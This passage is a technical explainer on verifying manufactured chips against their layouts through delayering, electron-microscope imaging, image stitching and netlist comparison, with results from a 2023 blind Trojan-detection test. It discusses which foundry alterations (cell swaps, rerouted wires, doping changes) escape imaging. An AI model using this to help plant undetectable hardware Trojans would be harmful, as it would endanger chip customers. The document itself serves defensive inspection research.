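# Imaging fabricated chips to check them against their designs: delayering, electron microscopy and X-rays

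## What does it mean for a chip to match its design?

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, which act as electrical switches, and the wiring that joins them into circuits. Most companies that design chips do not make them. They send a finished drawing to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips for other firms, and some months later they receive chips whose interiors they cannot see. Imaging is one way to check those chips against the drawing. An inspector can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each under a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which forms a picture by sweeping a focused beam of electrons across a surface. This destroys the chip. An inspector can also send X-rays through the chip from many angles and compute a three-dimensional picture of its interior. With either method, the inspector then compares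 the picture with the drawing and needs a rule for what counts as a match.

Such checks are in demand because chip factories are expensive. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, cite an estimate of $15–20 billion for a leading-edge plant in 2020, more than most chip companies and many governments can afford. They also note that as early as 2005, the US government named the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain.

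### From a logic description to silicon

Engineers start a design by writing a register-transfer level (RTL) description of what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock, in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. Synthesis software translates this text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of transistors that each perform one logic function, such as inversion or NAND. A large design uses the same cell many thousands of times.

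At this point the design still has no geometry until placement-and-routing software supplies it. The software sets the outline of the chip, typically puts a ring of connection pads around the edge, lays a grid over the core, places every cell on the grid and draws the wires between them. The result is the layout, a file in GDSII format that gives the shape and position of everything on every layer. The designer sends this file to the foundry, and an inspector later compares the chip against it.

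The cells are small, very regular and arranged in horizontal rows. Angstronomics' *the truth of tsmc 5nm*, an independent blog's analysis of electron micrographs of Apple's A15 processor, gives a row height of 210 nm and a distance of 51 nm from one transistor gate to the next. A four-transistor NAND gate is three of these distances wide, so it takes up about 153 by 210 nm, and some 31 million would fit into a square millimetre.

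The foundry turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. A machine projects the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and etching, metal deposition and ion implantation then turn the print into trenches, wires and transistors. Testing and packaging follow. One layer of the layout may need several masks. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* estimates roughly 87 masks for TSMC's 7 nm process and 81 for its 5 nm process, and SemiWiki also reports a slightly lower count at 5 nm. The number fell because extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength, can print in one exposure patterns that needed several exposures with older light.

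Different people could interfere at different points on this path. Before the layout exists, a dishonest employee, the supplier of a bought-in circuit block or someone who has subverted the design software could plant a change. Once the file leaves the design house, an attacker could edit it in transit or in the foundry's submission portal. Inside the foundry, an engineer with access to intermediate files could swap one cell for another, whoever handles the masks could alter them, and a process engineer could change the treatment of the wafer. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, stress that some of these attacks require little conspiracy. A single person with access to the files can swap cells, and the rest of the factory then makes chips from the altered file in good faith.

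Research on these attacks usually assumes that the layout can be trusted. Dorschel and colleagues leave out disloyal designers, subverted tools and malicious bought-in blocks. Trippel and colleagues trust every step, including tests on the finished chip, except the foundry's own. Imaging can hardly avoid this assumption, because the layout is its reference. If the layout contains a backdoor, the foundry will build it and the image will match. Imaging can therefore check the manufacture and the hand-over of a file, but a company that doubts its own design tools has to look for the fault in the RTL and the netlist.

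### The layers of a chip

The transistors lie at the bottom, in the surface of the silicon. In TSMC's 28 nm process they were flat. In its newer processes the current runs through fins, thin upright walls of silicon, and a gate that crosses the fins switches it on and off. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* lists the fins at 7 nm as 6 nm wide and 52 nm high. Trenches filled with insulator separate neighbouring transistors. The silicon on both sides of the gate contains dopants, small quantities of foreign atoms that determine how it conducts.

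The wiring sits above the transistors in a stack of metal layers, joined by vertical connections called vias. The fineness of a layer is usually measured by its pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, which grows towards the top of the stack. In the 7 nm process that WikiChip Fuse describes, the five lowest metal layers (M0 to M4) have a pitch of 40 nm, the next five 76 nm, the one above them 124 nm, and the top two 720 nm. The fine layers connect transistors within a cell and cells with their close neighbours, while the coarse layers carry power and signals over long distances because thick wires lose less.

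This order makes inspection harder because the features that identify a cell (its fins, gates, contacts and lowest wires) are both the smallest on the chip and the most deeply buried. They have a dozen metal layers on one side and the bulk of the silicon on the other. The upper layers are much easier to resolve, but images of them alone show only how signals and power travel between regions of the chip.

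### What "5 nm" and "3 nm" stand for

Foundries name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length. This length once had some connection with the transistor's dimensions. *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) reports minimum gate lengths of 27 to 32 nm in variants of TSMC's 28 nm process. Newer node names have lost that connection, and WikiChip calls "5 nm" a commercial name. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast quoted by EDACafe (2020), states that such numbers "do not correspond to any meaningful and measurable quantity" related to transistor density. Paolo Gargini, the roadmap's chairman, proposed replacing the names with a set of measured values, according to the magazine article *The Node Is Nonsense*.

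Two of those values are the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next) and the smallest metal pitch. Their product is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. The table below includes this product for four TSMC processes, with all lengths in nanometres.

| | 28 nm | 7 nm (N7) | 5 nm (N5) | 3 nm (N3E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 117–120 | 57 | 51 | 48 |
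| Fin pitch | no fins | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Smallest metal pitch | 90 | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Gate pitch × metal pitch (nm²) | about 10,500–10,800 | 2,280 | about 1,430 | about 1,100 |
| Source | WikiChip, Dixon-Warren | WikiChip Fuse | Angstronomics | WikiChip Fuse |

The sources differ in quality. For 28 nm, WikiChip's *28 nm lithography process* lists a gate pitch of 117 nm, while Dixon-Warren's *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology* reports 120 nm from physical analysis of chips made in three variants of the process. The N3E figures in WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) come from TSMC's own conference papers. The N5 column is weaker because TSMC's 2019 paper on that process gave no transistor dimensions, so WikiChip Fuse took its values from two micrographs with scale bars. The N5 gate pitch has some independent support. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* puts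 the pitch of TSMC's first 3 nm process 6 nm below that of N5, and WikiChip Fuse gives 45 nm for the 3 nm process, which implies 51 nm for N5.

The same node name can refer to different processes. TSMC has sold two quite different processes as "3 nm", the original N3B and the later N3E, which follow different design rules. By WikiChip's figures, the smallest metal pitch is 36 nm in Samsung's 5 nm process and 28 nm in TSMC's. An inspector therefore has to know the foundry and the exact process.

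Node names also make the newest chips sound harder to image than they are. From 28 nm to 3 nm, the number in the name shrinks by a factor of nine, but the gate pitch shrinks by a factor of only about 2.5 and the metal pitch by about 4. Between N5 and N3E, the gate pitch falls by 6% and the metal pitch by 18%. At "3 nm", an imaging method has to resolve a wire about 11.5 nm wide next to a gap of the same width, assuming that line and gap share the 23 nm metal pitch equally.

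### Three meanings of "match"

In the strictest sense, a chip matches its design if every fin, wire and via has the outline and position specified in the layout. Images provide more direct evidence of this property than of any other.

In a looser sense, a chip matches its design if it has the same connections. To check this, the inspector identifies each cell in the image, follows the wires and vias between the cells, reconstructs a netlist and compares it with the designer's. Two chips can have the same connections and still look different. Angstronomics mentions the inverter, the simplest cell, which a library may offer in a small version and in a larger one with two gates that can drive more current. Swapping one for the other changes the cell's outline and the speed at which the signal arrives, but the netlist still describes the same logic.

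The customer mostly cares that the chip behaves as designed, computing what the RTL describes for every input at the intended speed and doing nothing else. Images don't show this, and electrical tests measure it only for the inputs that the tester tries. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, of which only a tiny fraction can be tested. A chip can therefore pass all its tests and still contain a circuit that activates only on an input the tester never sent.

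Predicting a chip's behaviour from an image takes two inferences. The first is from shapes to connections, and it can fail because some cells with different functions look alike in the image. The second is from connections to behaviour, and it fails if a transistor has the right outline but does not switch as it should, for example because its dopants are wrong. A claim that a chip "matches" its design is much stronger if it covers both inferences than if it means only that software found no difference between two pictures.

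### Why the shapes never match exactly

Even an honest foundry does not reproduce the layout exactly, partly because of the light it prints with. TSMC's 7 nm process uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm, nearly five times the smallest metal pitch. Light of that wavelength blurs small shapes, so square corners come out round and lines come out short. Foundries compensate with optical proximity correction, in which they deliberately distort the mask by shifting edges and adding small extensions at corners and line ends. This brings the silicon closer to the layout, but some rounding remains.

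The finest layers differ from the drawing in another way. The light cannot print lines this close together in one exposure, so the foundry builds up the pattern in stages. According to James, TSMC first needed this for its critical layers at the 20 nm node. For M0 to M4 at 7 nm, the foundry uses self-aligned double patterning. It prints temporary strips, coats their sides and removes the strips, and the remaining coatings define twice as many lines as the mask had strips. Because such a mask does not match the finished metal, the silicon has to be compared with the layout rather than with the masks.

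Finished chips also contain structures that do no computing, such as the filler cells that occupy gaps in the rows of standard cells. Software also adds pieces of unconnected metal where the wiring is sparse, because the foundry polishes each metal layer flat, and polishing works evenly only if the density of metal is fairly uniform. If the foundry adds this metal after it receives the layout, the chip will contain many shapes that the designer never drew. The inspector can ask the foundry for a record of them, which means relying on the party under inspection, or can check that each unexpected piece of metal connects to nothing.

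Ordinary variation in manufacturing also makes chips differ from their designs. A modern process has on the order of a thousand steps, and none repeats perfectly from wafer to wafer or from one edge of a chip to the other. For example, the contacts that reach down to a transistor may land slightly to one side. TSMC's data for N3B, which WikiChip Fuse reproduces, show that displacements of up to 3 nm in either direction have little effect on leakage current, because that process protects the gate with an insulating cap. A chip with such a displacement works even though its contacts are not exactly where the layout puts them.

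Any comparison of shapes therefore needs a tolerance, which is harder to choose for smaller features. In the finest wiring at 28 nm, a line is about 45 nm wide, so an edge 3 nm out of place is an error of 7%. In N3E's finest layer, the same 3 nm is 26% of the line width. If the tolerance is too tight, the comparison will flag sound parts as altered (false positives), and if it is too loose, altered parts will pass (false negatives). If an attacker changes a dimension by less than the normal variation, no tolerance can distinguish the altered chip from an unaltered one using that shape alone.

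### Hardware Trojans and other alterations

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, concealed change to a chip that alters what it does. Trippel and colleagues divide it into a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which can leak information, change the chip's internal state or disable the system. An attacker wants a trigger that is small and goes off only after a rare series of events, which the attacker can cause but a tester will not produce by chance. Their main example is A2, an earlier demonstration in which researchers added a tiny analogue trigger to the finished layout of a processor. An attacker could activate it from an ordinary program without special privileges and then take over the machine.

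Trippel and colleagues sort Trojans by whether the foundry adds, substitutes or removes circuitry to insert them. When checking images, it is more useful to sort them by what changes in the silicon, because that determines which layer must be imaged.

Added cells bring new transistors and wires. The attacker needs empty places among the existing cells, a route to some wire that matters for security, and further wiring to join the parts of the Trojan. The attacker cannot enlarge the chip because the customer would notice. Moving existing cells is also risky, since it can upset the circuit's timing and delay a delivery that usually takes three months. Designers can make insertion harder by packing the layout tightly, but they cannot fill every gap with cells that would reveal tampering, because the wiring would no longer fit. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of a processor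 and two accelerators, with various defences, and found that all the existing defences were incomplete. Added cells are comparatively easy for an inspector to spot, however, because the image shows transistors where the layout has none.

Substituting one cell for another changes neither the number of cells nor their positions. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues knew of no substitution Trojan that was demonstrably both stealthy and controllable, but Dorschel and colleagues have since built one, a backdoor in a small processor made by exchanging cells that look alike under the microscope.

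Rerouting wires changes a chip's connections but not its cells. An attacker might cut a line, move a via or join two wires that should be separate. An inspector who has photographed only the transistors and the lowest contacts cannot find such a change in the higher metal layers.

A change in doping or dimensions affects how a transistor or wire works but leaves the netlist the same. Altered doping may not show up in an ordinary image, and a slightly narrower wire may fall within the tolerance.

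Dorschel and colleagues believe there is no practical defence against a foundry with unlimited freedom to alter the chip. They therefore consider only an attacker who swaps cells from the same library, which requires no visible departure from normal production. They exclude changes to doping, to the process, and to the masks beyond those needed for a swap. The restriction is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can conclude from a detection rate. Finding every swapped cell in a test does not establish that a method can detect rerouted wires or altered dopants.

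## How is a chip taken apart and photographed layer by layer?

To find rerouted wires as well as swapped cells, an inspector needs a picture of every layer, but each layer hides the one beneath it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides the destructive method into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognising the structures in them and extracting a netlist. The equipment costs millions of dollars. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

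### Opening the package and thinning the die

The die is the piece of silicon inside a package. Most packages are plastic, and acid dissolves them. Advanced packages can hold several dies under one metal lid, which a milling machine cuts away.

The laboratory often sacrifices one chip first to learn how the others are built. A focused ion beam (FIB) fires heavy ions at one spot to dig a trench with a clean wall, which exposes all the layers in cross-section for the SEM to photograph. The image shows each layer's material and thickness, which the operator needs to know before choosing how to remove it. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) add in *CRESS* that a laboratory with a database of known manufacturing processes can also identify the process from such measurements.

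The same instrument can shave the wall back slice by slice and photograph each new face. This produces a three-dimensional picture of a small region but destroys that region. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that chip inspectors use FIB-SEM techniques of this kind when they need the highest spatial resolution.

The circuit sits on several hundred micrometres of plain silicon. To reach the transistors from the back, a laboratory must first grind most of this silicon away. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) thin the silicon mechanically until less than 5 µm remains, then remove the rest with a gas.

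### Taking off one layer

Laboratories usually combine several techniques to remove a layer. Polishing wears the surface down with an abrasive, often in a chemically active slurry. It is quick but tends to cut deeper near the edges of the die. In wet etching, a liquid dissolves one material but not another, so the etching can stop when it reaches a different material. Reactive ion etching works similarly but uses a plasma instead of a liquid. Ion milling uses a beam of argon or xenon ions to physically knock atoms out of the surface.

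Ion milling gives good control over depth, but copper and the insulator around it wear away at different speeds, so a flat surface soon develops ridges. To prevent this, DiBattista and colleagues add water vapour to their argon beam. The vapour settles on the surface and slows the milling of each material until the rates are equal. Their beam is about 200 µm wide and scans across the die. Other machines use a beam 5 to 20 cm across, which covers a whole chip at once.

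The operator also has to know when to stop. One method analyses the atoms that leave the surface. The copper signal rises when the beam enters a metal layer and falls when it reaches the insulator below. In Douglass's example of a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks the fifth layer from the bottom. The chip then goes to the microscope and comes back for the next layer. DiBattista and colleagues watch the ultraviolet light that the struck atoms emit, which has a different wavelength for silicon oxide than for copper or tungsten.

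Different layers need different techniques. On one 45 nm chip with 24 layers to expose, polishing and wet etching were adequate for much of the wiring. The two transistor layers were only 65 and 80 nm thick, and polishing could easily have gone through them. The laboratory therefore turned the sample over, etched away the silicon from the back and finished with a xenon beam.

### How an electron microscope forms its picture

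As an SEM's beam sweeps over the chip, a detector counts the electrons that come back from each point, and the count sets the brightness of one pixel. These electrons are of two kinds, which carry different information.

Secondary electrons are slow electrons that the beam knocks out of the sample. They escape only from the top few nanometres, and more easily at edges, so they reveal the shape of the surface. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that have bounced off atomic nuclei. Heavy atoms send back more of them than light ones, so copper and tungsten look bright against the insulator. Laboratories therefore prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers and secondary electrons for transistor gates, as Karadağ and colleagues found.

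In an account of work at TechInsights, a company that takes apart other firms' chips, James compares imaging with backscattered electrons and with secondary electrons. Backscattered electrons come from below the surface, so their images show less of the dirt and scratching that delayering leaves. But they need a stronger beam, a higher voltage and more time per pixel, and the images are less sharp.

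The width of the beam and the spread of electrons inside the sample limit the resolution much more than the electrons' wavelength, which is under 0.02 nm at 5,000 volts. By a standard estimate, electrons travel about half a micrometre into copper at 10,000 volts and about 10 nm at 1,000 volts. If they travel too deep, two layers can appear in one picture. In images of one chip that the laboratory had milled down to its sixth metal layer, only that layer was visible at 8,000 volts, but the fifth also showed through at 12,000 volts.

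Software needs some margin on top of this, and James gives a rule of 5 to 10 pixels per feature. In Samsung's Exynos 990, a 7 nm phone processor, the lower wires have a pitch of 36 nm but are only 6 nm apart, so a laboratory needs 1 nm pixels. The gap is a sixth of the pitch, rather than the half assumed above for N3E, so pitch alone can make a chip look easier to image than it is. At 1 nm per pixel, each square millimetre of each layer takes a trillion pixels, or a terabyte at one byte per pixel.

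### From the front or from the back

Delayering from the front removes the coarse wiring first and reaches the transistors last. Unevenness builds up on the way down, so the surface is least flat at the fine lower layers, which need flatness most. If removal varies by 1% across the die, removing 3 µm of wiring leaves the surface uneven by 30 nm, which is comparable to the thickness of the lowest metal layers.

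Starting from the back reverses this order. DiBattista and colleagues remove the last few micrometres of silicon with xenon difluoride, a gas that etches silicon and stops at the insulator in the trenches between transistors. This exposes the transistor level before the laboratory removes any wiring, and the finest metal layers come next. While some silicon remains, the microscope can also show the wells, the large doped regions in which the transistors sit. Regions with different doping take on different voltages under the beam, so they differ in brightness. This helps to distinguish the two types of transistor and identify the power and ground wires.

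The gas also etches away the fins, leaving only the structures around them, including the trench insulation. A defect in a fin can therefore show up afterwards only if it also changed the shape of those structures. Dorschel and colleagues analysed backside images of chips from 90 to 28 nm. The useful features in these images are bright dots where vias meet the transistors and grey areas of trench insulation. The team identifies each cell by its pattern of dots.

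Access from the back is less simple on some of the newest chips, which carry their power wiring on that side. The instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific describes new workflows for reaching the transistors under this wiring. TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes still have their wiring on the front.

### From tiles to a list of connections

One SEM image covers a tiny part of a layer. In *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues estimate that imaging a 1 cm² die with 4 nm pixels takes a million images. With 1 nm pixels, it would take sixteen times as many images of the same pixel count.

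The stage that carries the sample cannot position it to the nanometre. Neighbouring tiles therefore overlap, and software shifts one against the other until the features in the overlap coincide. James requires every seam to be right to within one or two pixels. Because most tiles have several neighbours, there are more measured shifts than unknown positions, and some of the measurements contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues look for the positions x that make this sum as small as possible:

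Σ w_ab · |R_ab x_a − x_b − t_ab|² + β · Σ |x_i − s_i|²

The first part runs over pairs of neighbouring tiles. R_ab and t_ab are the rotation and shift measured in their overlap, and the weight w_ab is the number of matched points, so a seam with more matches counts for more. The second part ties tiles to known reference positions s_i, and β sets the strength of that tie. The software discards measurements that differ from the majority, and requests a new image where there is no majority.

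To stack the finished mosaics, the software picks anchor points in neighbouring layers and warps one mosaic until its points line up with the other's. Each via then ends on the wire it connects to.

Software then segments the images, labelling each pixel as wire, via or background. Real images contain a continuous range of greys rather than one shade for each category, and a brightness threshold that suits one tile fails on the next. TechInsights photographs each region twice, once with settings that bring out the vias and once for the wires, and trains neural networks to label the pixels.

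These networks work poorly on new chips. Gehrmann and colleagues took a general image model from Meta and trained it on SEM images of metal layers. Their full collection covered 48 layers from 14 chips, at nodes from 200 to 20 nm. They scored the model by the faults that matter in a circuit: broken wires, false connections between wires, false wires and missing wires. After training on seven chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on other images of those chips and 5.53% on the other seven chips. The best earlier method they could reproduce had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25%. Even if only six wires in a thousand came out wrong, a layer with a million wires would contain about 6,000 faults.

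The usual way to identify cells is to compare each patch of the transistor level with reference pictures of the cells in the library. Hepp and colleagues note that when the images are too poor for this, the laboratory has to identify single transistors and work out from their connections which gate they form. Once the cells are known, the software traces the wires and vias between them and writes the netlist.

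### How errors reach the circuit

The most basic fault is a sloping surface. Part of the image then shows one layer and part shows another, so a wire appears to end where the surface leaves its layer, and the netlist contains a break that isn't in the chip. If the ion beam or polishing goes too deep, it removes wires and vias. Differences in the circuit can also make the surface uneven. DiBattista and colleagues found remnants of the layer above on their 10 nm chips in places with many capacitors, which had collected charge from the ion beam and worn away more slowly than their surroundings.

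A particle of residue or dust across a gap looks like a bridge between two wires, and one on top of a wire can hide the wire. Dorschel and colleagues found a third problem in the 65 nm images, where the software misidentified many bright specks as vias.

The electron beam leaves electrons on the insulator that cannot drain away, an effect called charging. These trapped electrons deflect the beam, which distorts the image, and they also change the image's brightness. A thin coat of gold or some conductive paint reduces charging. In images of the second metal layer of the 10 nm chips, some wires were much brighter than others, although all were intact. A program that identifies wires by brightness would leave the dim ones out of the netlist. Neural networks have looked more promising on such images.

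The picture can also be slightly stretched or rotated, or the stage may drift during a scan. Wires then don't meet at the edge of a tile, and the frame that the software draws around a cell includes part of the neighbouring cell. In the images that Dorschel and colleagues used, vias from the next cell regularly fell inside the frame, and their software had to remove them before comparing anything.

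Stitching faults are harder to spot, because a wrong seam can look perfect. Where the overlap shows only evenly spaced parallel wires, a tile shifted by exactly the distance from one wire to the next fits as well as one in the right place. Every wire that crosses the seam then appears to join its neighbour, so one bad seam can produce dozens of wrong connections. Zhang and colleagues call these picket-fence artefacts. James describes the same problem with the unconnected metal that fills empty areas, and the remedy is to compare more than one edge of the tile.

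All of this gets worse as layers become thinner. If a metal layer is 40 nm thick and the die is 10 mm wide, a tilt of four parts in a million is enough to put one edge of the die in the next layer. The same tilt would be harmless in the coarse wiring, where a layer may be 800 nm thick. Thin layers also let the next layer show through in the image unless the operator lowers the voltage, but a lower voltage makes the signal from the metal harder to separate. If the beam spends the same time on each unit of area, smaller pixels receive fewer electrons and the image becomes grainier. In the four chips that Dorschel and colleagues compared, the 28 nm images had markedly more noise and less contrast than those of the three older chips.

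Software can catch some of these faults because a real chip obeys design rules, so a wire narrower than the process allows is probably an artefact. Karadağ and colleagues still consider manual correction unavoidable. They also note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because a mistake in delayering cannot be undone. The finished stack may then combine layers from different chips, so it might not show a change present in only some of them.

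### With and without the layout

Reverse engineers often begin with a chip whose design they do not know. They may have to build the cell library from the images by grouping patches that look alike and working out each group's function. After months of work, they have a netlist in which nothing is named. In a second, open-ended phase, they look for structure in the netlist, such as which gates form a bus, where the control logic sits and what a block computes.

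Verification is easier because the layout already gives the type, position and orientation of every cell, so the software only has to judge whether each spot looks like the cell that belongs there. Inspectors can also reduce noise by combining images of the same cell type. Dorschel and colleagues align 50 images of each type and keep only the vias that appear in most of them, which is feasible because a library has at most a few hundred types. Inspectors can also use layout files to generate synthetic images for training a neural network. The open-ended phase of working out what the circuitry does is largely unnecessary, since unexpected circuitry counts as a finding even if nobody understands its purpose.

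If the software uses the design layout to repair a doubtful spot in an image, it fills in what the foundry was supposed to build, and may hide an alteration as well as remove dirt. An inspector can avoid this by extracting the netlist from the images alone, then comparing it with the designer's netlist through a proof that the two are logically equivalent. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) takes this approach. Its tools recover the design from a physical chip, and partitioning the recovered circuit helped locate a cryptographic module. However, every imaging fault then counts as a possible alteration, and formal proofs of equivalence scale poorly to large designs.

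### What laboratories have shown at 7 nm and below

Commercial laboratories have looked inside chips of these generations. TechInsights lists two 7 nm variants from the Chinese foundry SMIC and the TSMC 3 nm process in Apple's A17 Pro among the processes it has verified. According to TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*, the company reported in July 2023 that it had found Samsung's 3 nm process, which wraps the gate all the way around the channel, in a chip for mining cryptocurrency. SemiWiki says TechInsights' work on TSMC's N3E yielded all the pitches needed to calculate transistor density. These process analyses need only a few cross-sections and small patches, because a pitch is the same wherever one measures it, whereas a Trojan may be in only one place.

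Circuit images at these nodes cover small areas too. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the equipment, advertises automated delayering for 7 and 5 nm logic and illustrates it with an area of 200 by 200 µm. That is 0.04% of a 1 cm² die, though at the density worked out above for 5 nm it could hold about 1.2 million NAND gates. *Enabling Automated Sample Delayering, Imaging, and Probing Prep* also covers isolating single metal and via layers at 5 to 7 nm, for finding defects and validating designs. James describes a workflow for 5 nm and beyond. In his larger timing example, aligning a mosaic of 567 tiles took 33 hours on an ordinary processor and 17 minutes on rented cloud computers. With 1 nm pixels, those tiles would cover about 0.15 mm².

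The public evidence for whole dies goes only as far as an older node, 10 nm. At that node, DiBattista and colleagues removed layers across the full chip and imaged them with a microscope that uses many electron beams in parallel. RAVEN, a US intelligence programme for the rapid imaging of chips, funded the work. The published images show a memory block and the logic near it. They resolve single vias, and the largest is about 64 by 50 µm. They demonstrate that delayering works at that scale, apart from material left at the capacitors, but they do not amount to an extracted circuit.

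Academic research lags further behind. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with fin-shaped transistors and none on the gate-all-around transistors that followed, and they conclude that current nodes cannot be properly verified. Their conclusion fits the published record but may understate what is possible, because much of the practical work is done by companies and government agencies that have little reason to publish. Some government laboratories do report their methods. *Backside Delayering of Integrated Circuits for Digital Forensic Analysis* (van der Biezen, Fukami and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Dutch and Swedish national forensic laboratories, which try to recover evidence from seized devices and may have only one chip to work with.

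## How well does comparing electron-microscope images with the layout find alterations?

Once a laboratory has joined its images into a picture of a layer, software checks, place by place, whether the silicon matches the layout. Most of the public evidence on the software's accuracy comes from one set of images. In 2023 Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues published *Red team vs. blue team*, a blind test on four chips, and released the images and layouts. Dorschel and colleagues re-analysed the same images in March 2026. Other researchers can seldom check results in this field. Karadağ and colleagues found 30 published tools and datasets among the 187 papers they reviewed, and could reproduce the key results with only seven.

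### From comparing pictures to comparing cells

The most direct method is to lay one image over another and look for differences. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues tried this on a smart-card chip, which they thinned from the back and imaged at the transistor level. They did not have the layout, so they used a high-quality image that was slow to take as the reference. They then edited faster, noisier images to simulate alterations such as a replaced gate or an extra inverter.

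After filtering out noise and reducing both images to black and white, their software computed the structural similarity index for small windows x and y at the same place in the two images. Its usual form is:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. A difference in overall brightness lowers the first factor, and a difference in the pattern of light and dark lowers the second. The places with low scores form a map of suspected alterations.

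The map showed planted changes, but noise in the faster images also produced false positives, typically spots of a few pixels. The team removed many of these by erosion, which removes pixels from the edge of every spot until the small ones disappear. Erosion can also delete a small real change, and the annotated results mark a false negative and some remaining false positives.

This test was easier than a real inspection because both pictures were photographs, so the rounded corners that distinguish silicon from a drawing appeared in both. A real comparison will also flag legitimate changes that the foundry makes without telling the designer. Vashistha and colleagues note that a foundry may add or remove contacts to improve its yield, and sometimes moves or resizes a cell.

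Other methods compare cells instead of pixels, checking the image of each cell against a reference for the cell type specified in the layout. *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (Courbon, 2019) reports error-free recognition of standard cells in images taken from the front of a chip. How well this works on other chips depends on how different the cells in their libraries look from one another.

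### The blind test of 2023

A realistic test needs chips with known alterations, but nobody can change the circuit of a finished chip. Moos therefore altered the layouts instead, making small changes in 40 places, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team had both the layouts and the matching chips because he had designed chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm during his doctorate and had them manufactured. Puschner's group then searched for the differences without knowing what Moos had changed or where.

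Editing the layout tests whether the software can find a swapped cell nearly as well as altering the chip would, because the software detects a mismatch between the two regardless of which one changed. But an edited layout cannot imitate an attack that leaves the layout unchanged, such as a change in doping, because the chip under the microscope would still contain normal transistors.

The team took several thousand images of the lowest layers. They inspected a small area, about 2 mm² on the chip shown in Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. They had difficulty aligning the layout precisely with the images and keeping the chips clean. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

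Puschner's team found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5%), and all three they missed were on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000.

These totals overstate how well the method worked at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues list the results for the 24 changes in which Moos had replaced one cell with another, six on each chip. The 2023 software found all 18 replacements at the three larger nodes but missed three of the six at 28 nm. Those three were the only misses in the test. With only six cases, the true detection rate for such changes at 28 nm could be from about 12% to 88%.

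Most of the false positives were also at 28 nm, where the software produced 343 of the 496. *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips* (Tupe, 2023) mentions the 500 false positives alongside the success at the three larger nodes, which could give the impression that they occurred at those nodes.

Even in a test with 40 planted changes, only about 7% of the flags marked an actual change. A real chip may contain two altered cells or none, so almost every flag would be false, and someone would have to examine them all. This is feasible for the few hundred flags on Moos's chips, but an AI accelerator has far more cells.

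### Turning each cell into a set of points

The misses at 28 nm had two possible causes. Puschner's team partly blamed the images and hoped that a cleaner room, a microscope built for photographing chips and better algorithms would help. But some cells might look the same from the back, and then a sharper image of the same features would not help. Dorschel and colleagues set out to separate the two causes.

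The 2023 software used two comparison methods. Template matching calculates how well the brightness values in a cell's image agree with those in a reference image. Via matching focuses on the vias, which appear as bright dots. Dorschel and colleagues went further, discarding the image and keeping only the coordinates of the vias.

They find these coordinates with persistent homology, a method from topology that treats the brightness of the image as the height of a landscape under water. As the water level falls, a bright via emerges early as an island and joins the surrounding land much later, while a speck of noise merges almost as soon as it emerges. The software keeps the peaks that stay separate over a large drop in water level. At 28 nm, a plain brightness threshold no longer separated the vias from the background. Finding the vias on a laptop took one hour for the 90 nm chip and 20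 hours for the 28 nm chip.

The software then combines 50 randomly chosen instances of each cell type into a clean reference. For each pair of instances, it tries every shift that places at least one via of one instance on a via of the other, and keeps the shift that matches the most vias. Two vias count as matched if they are closer together than half the smallest spacing between features in that manufacturing process. A majority vote then decides which vias stay in the reference.

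The vote suppresses random errors. If the software detects a via in only 80% of the images and its errors are independent, the chance that a vote among 50 images misses that via is about two in a million. The team also checked every reference by eye and had to recompute fewer than one in ten.

A vote cannot correct an error that all 50 images share. If the microscope's contrast is too low to show a faint via in any of them, the reference will lack it. Two cells that differ only in that via would then appear identical, although a better image could show the difference.

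To compare two cell types, the software aligns their references and divides the number of matched vias by the total number of vias, which gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. In the team's example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias in total, and 12 of them have a partner within the matching distance, so the score is 12/16 = 0.75. Of the other four, two are missing from one of the cells, and two, one from each cell, are too far apart to match.

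### How alike the cells are

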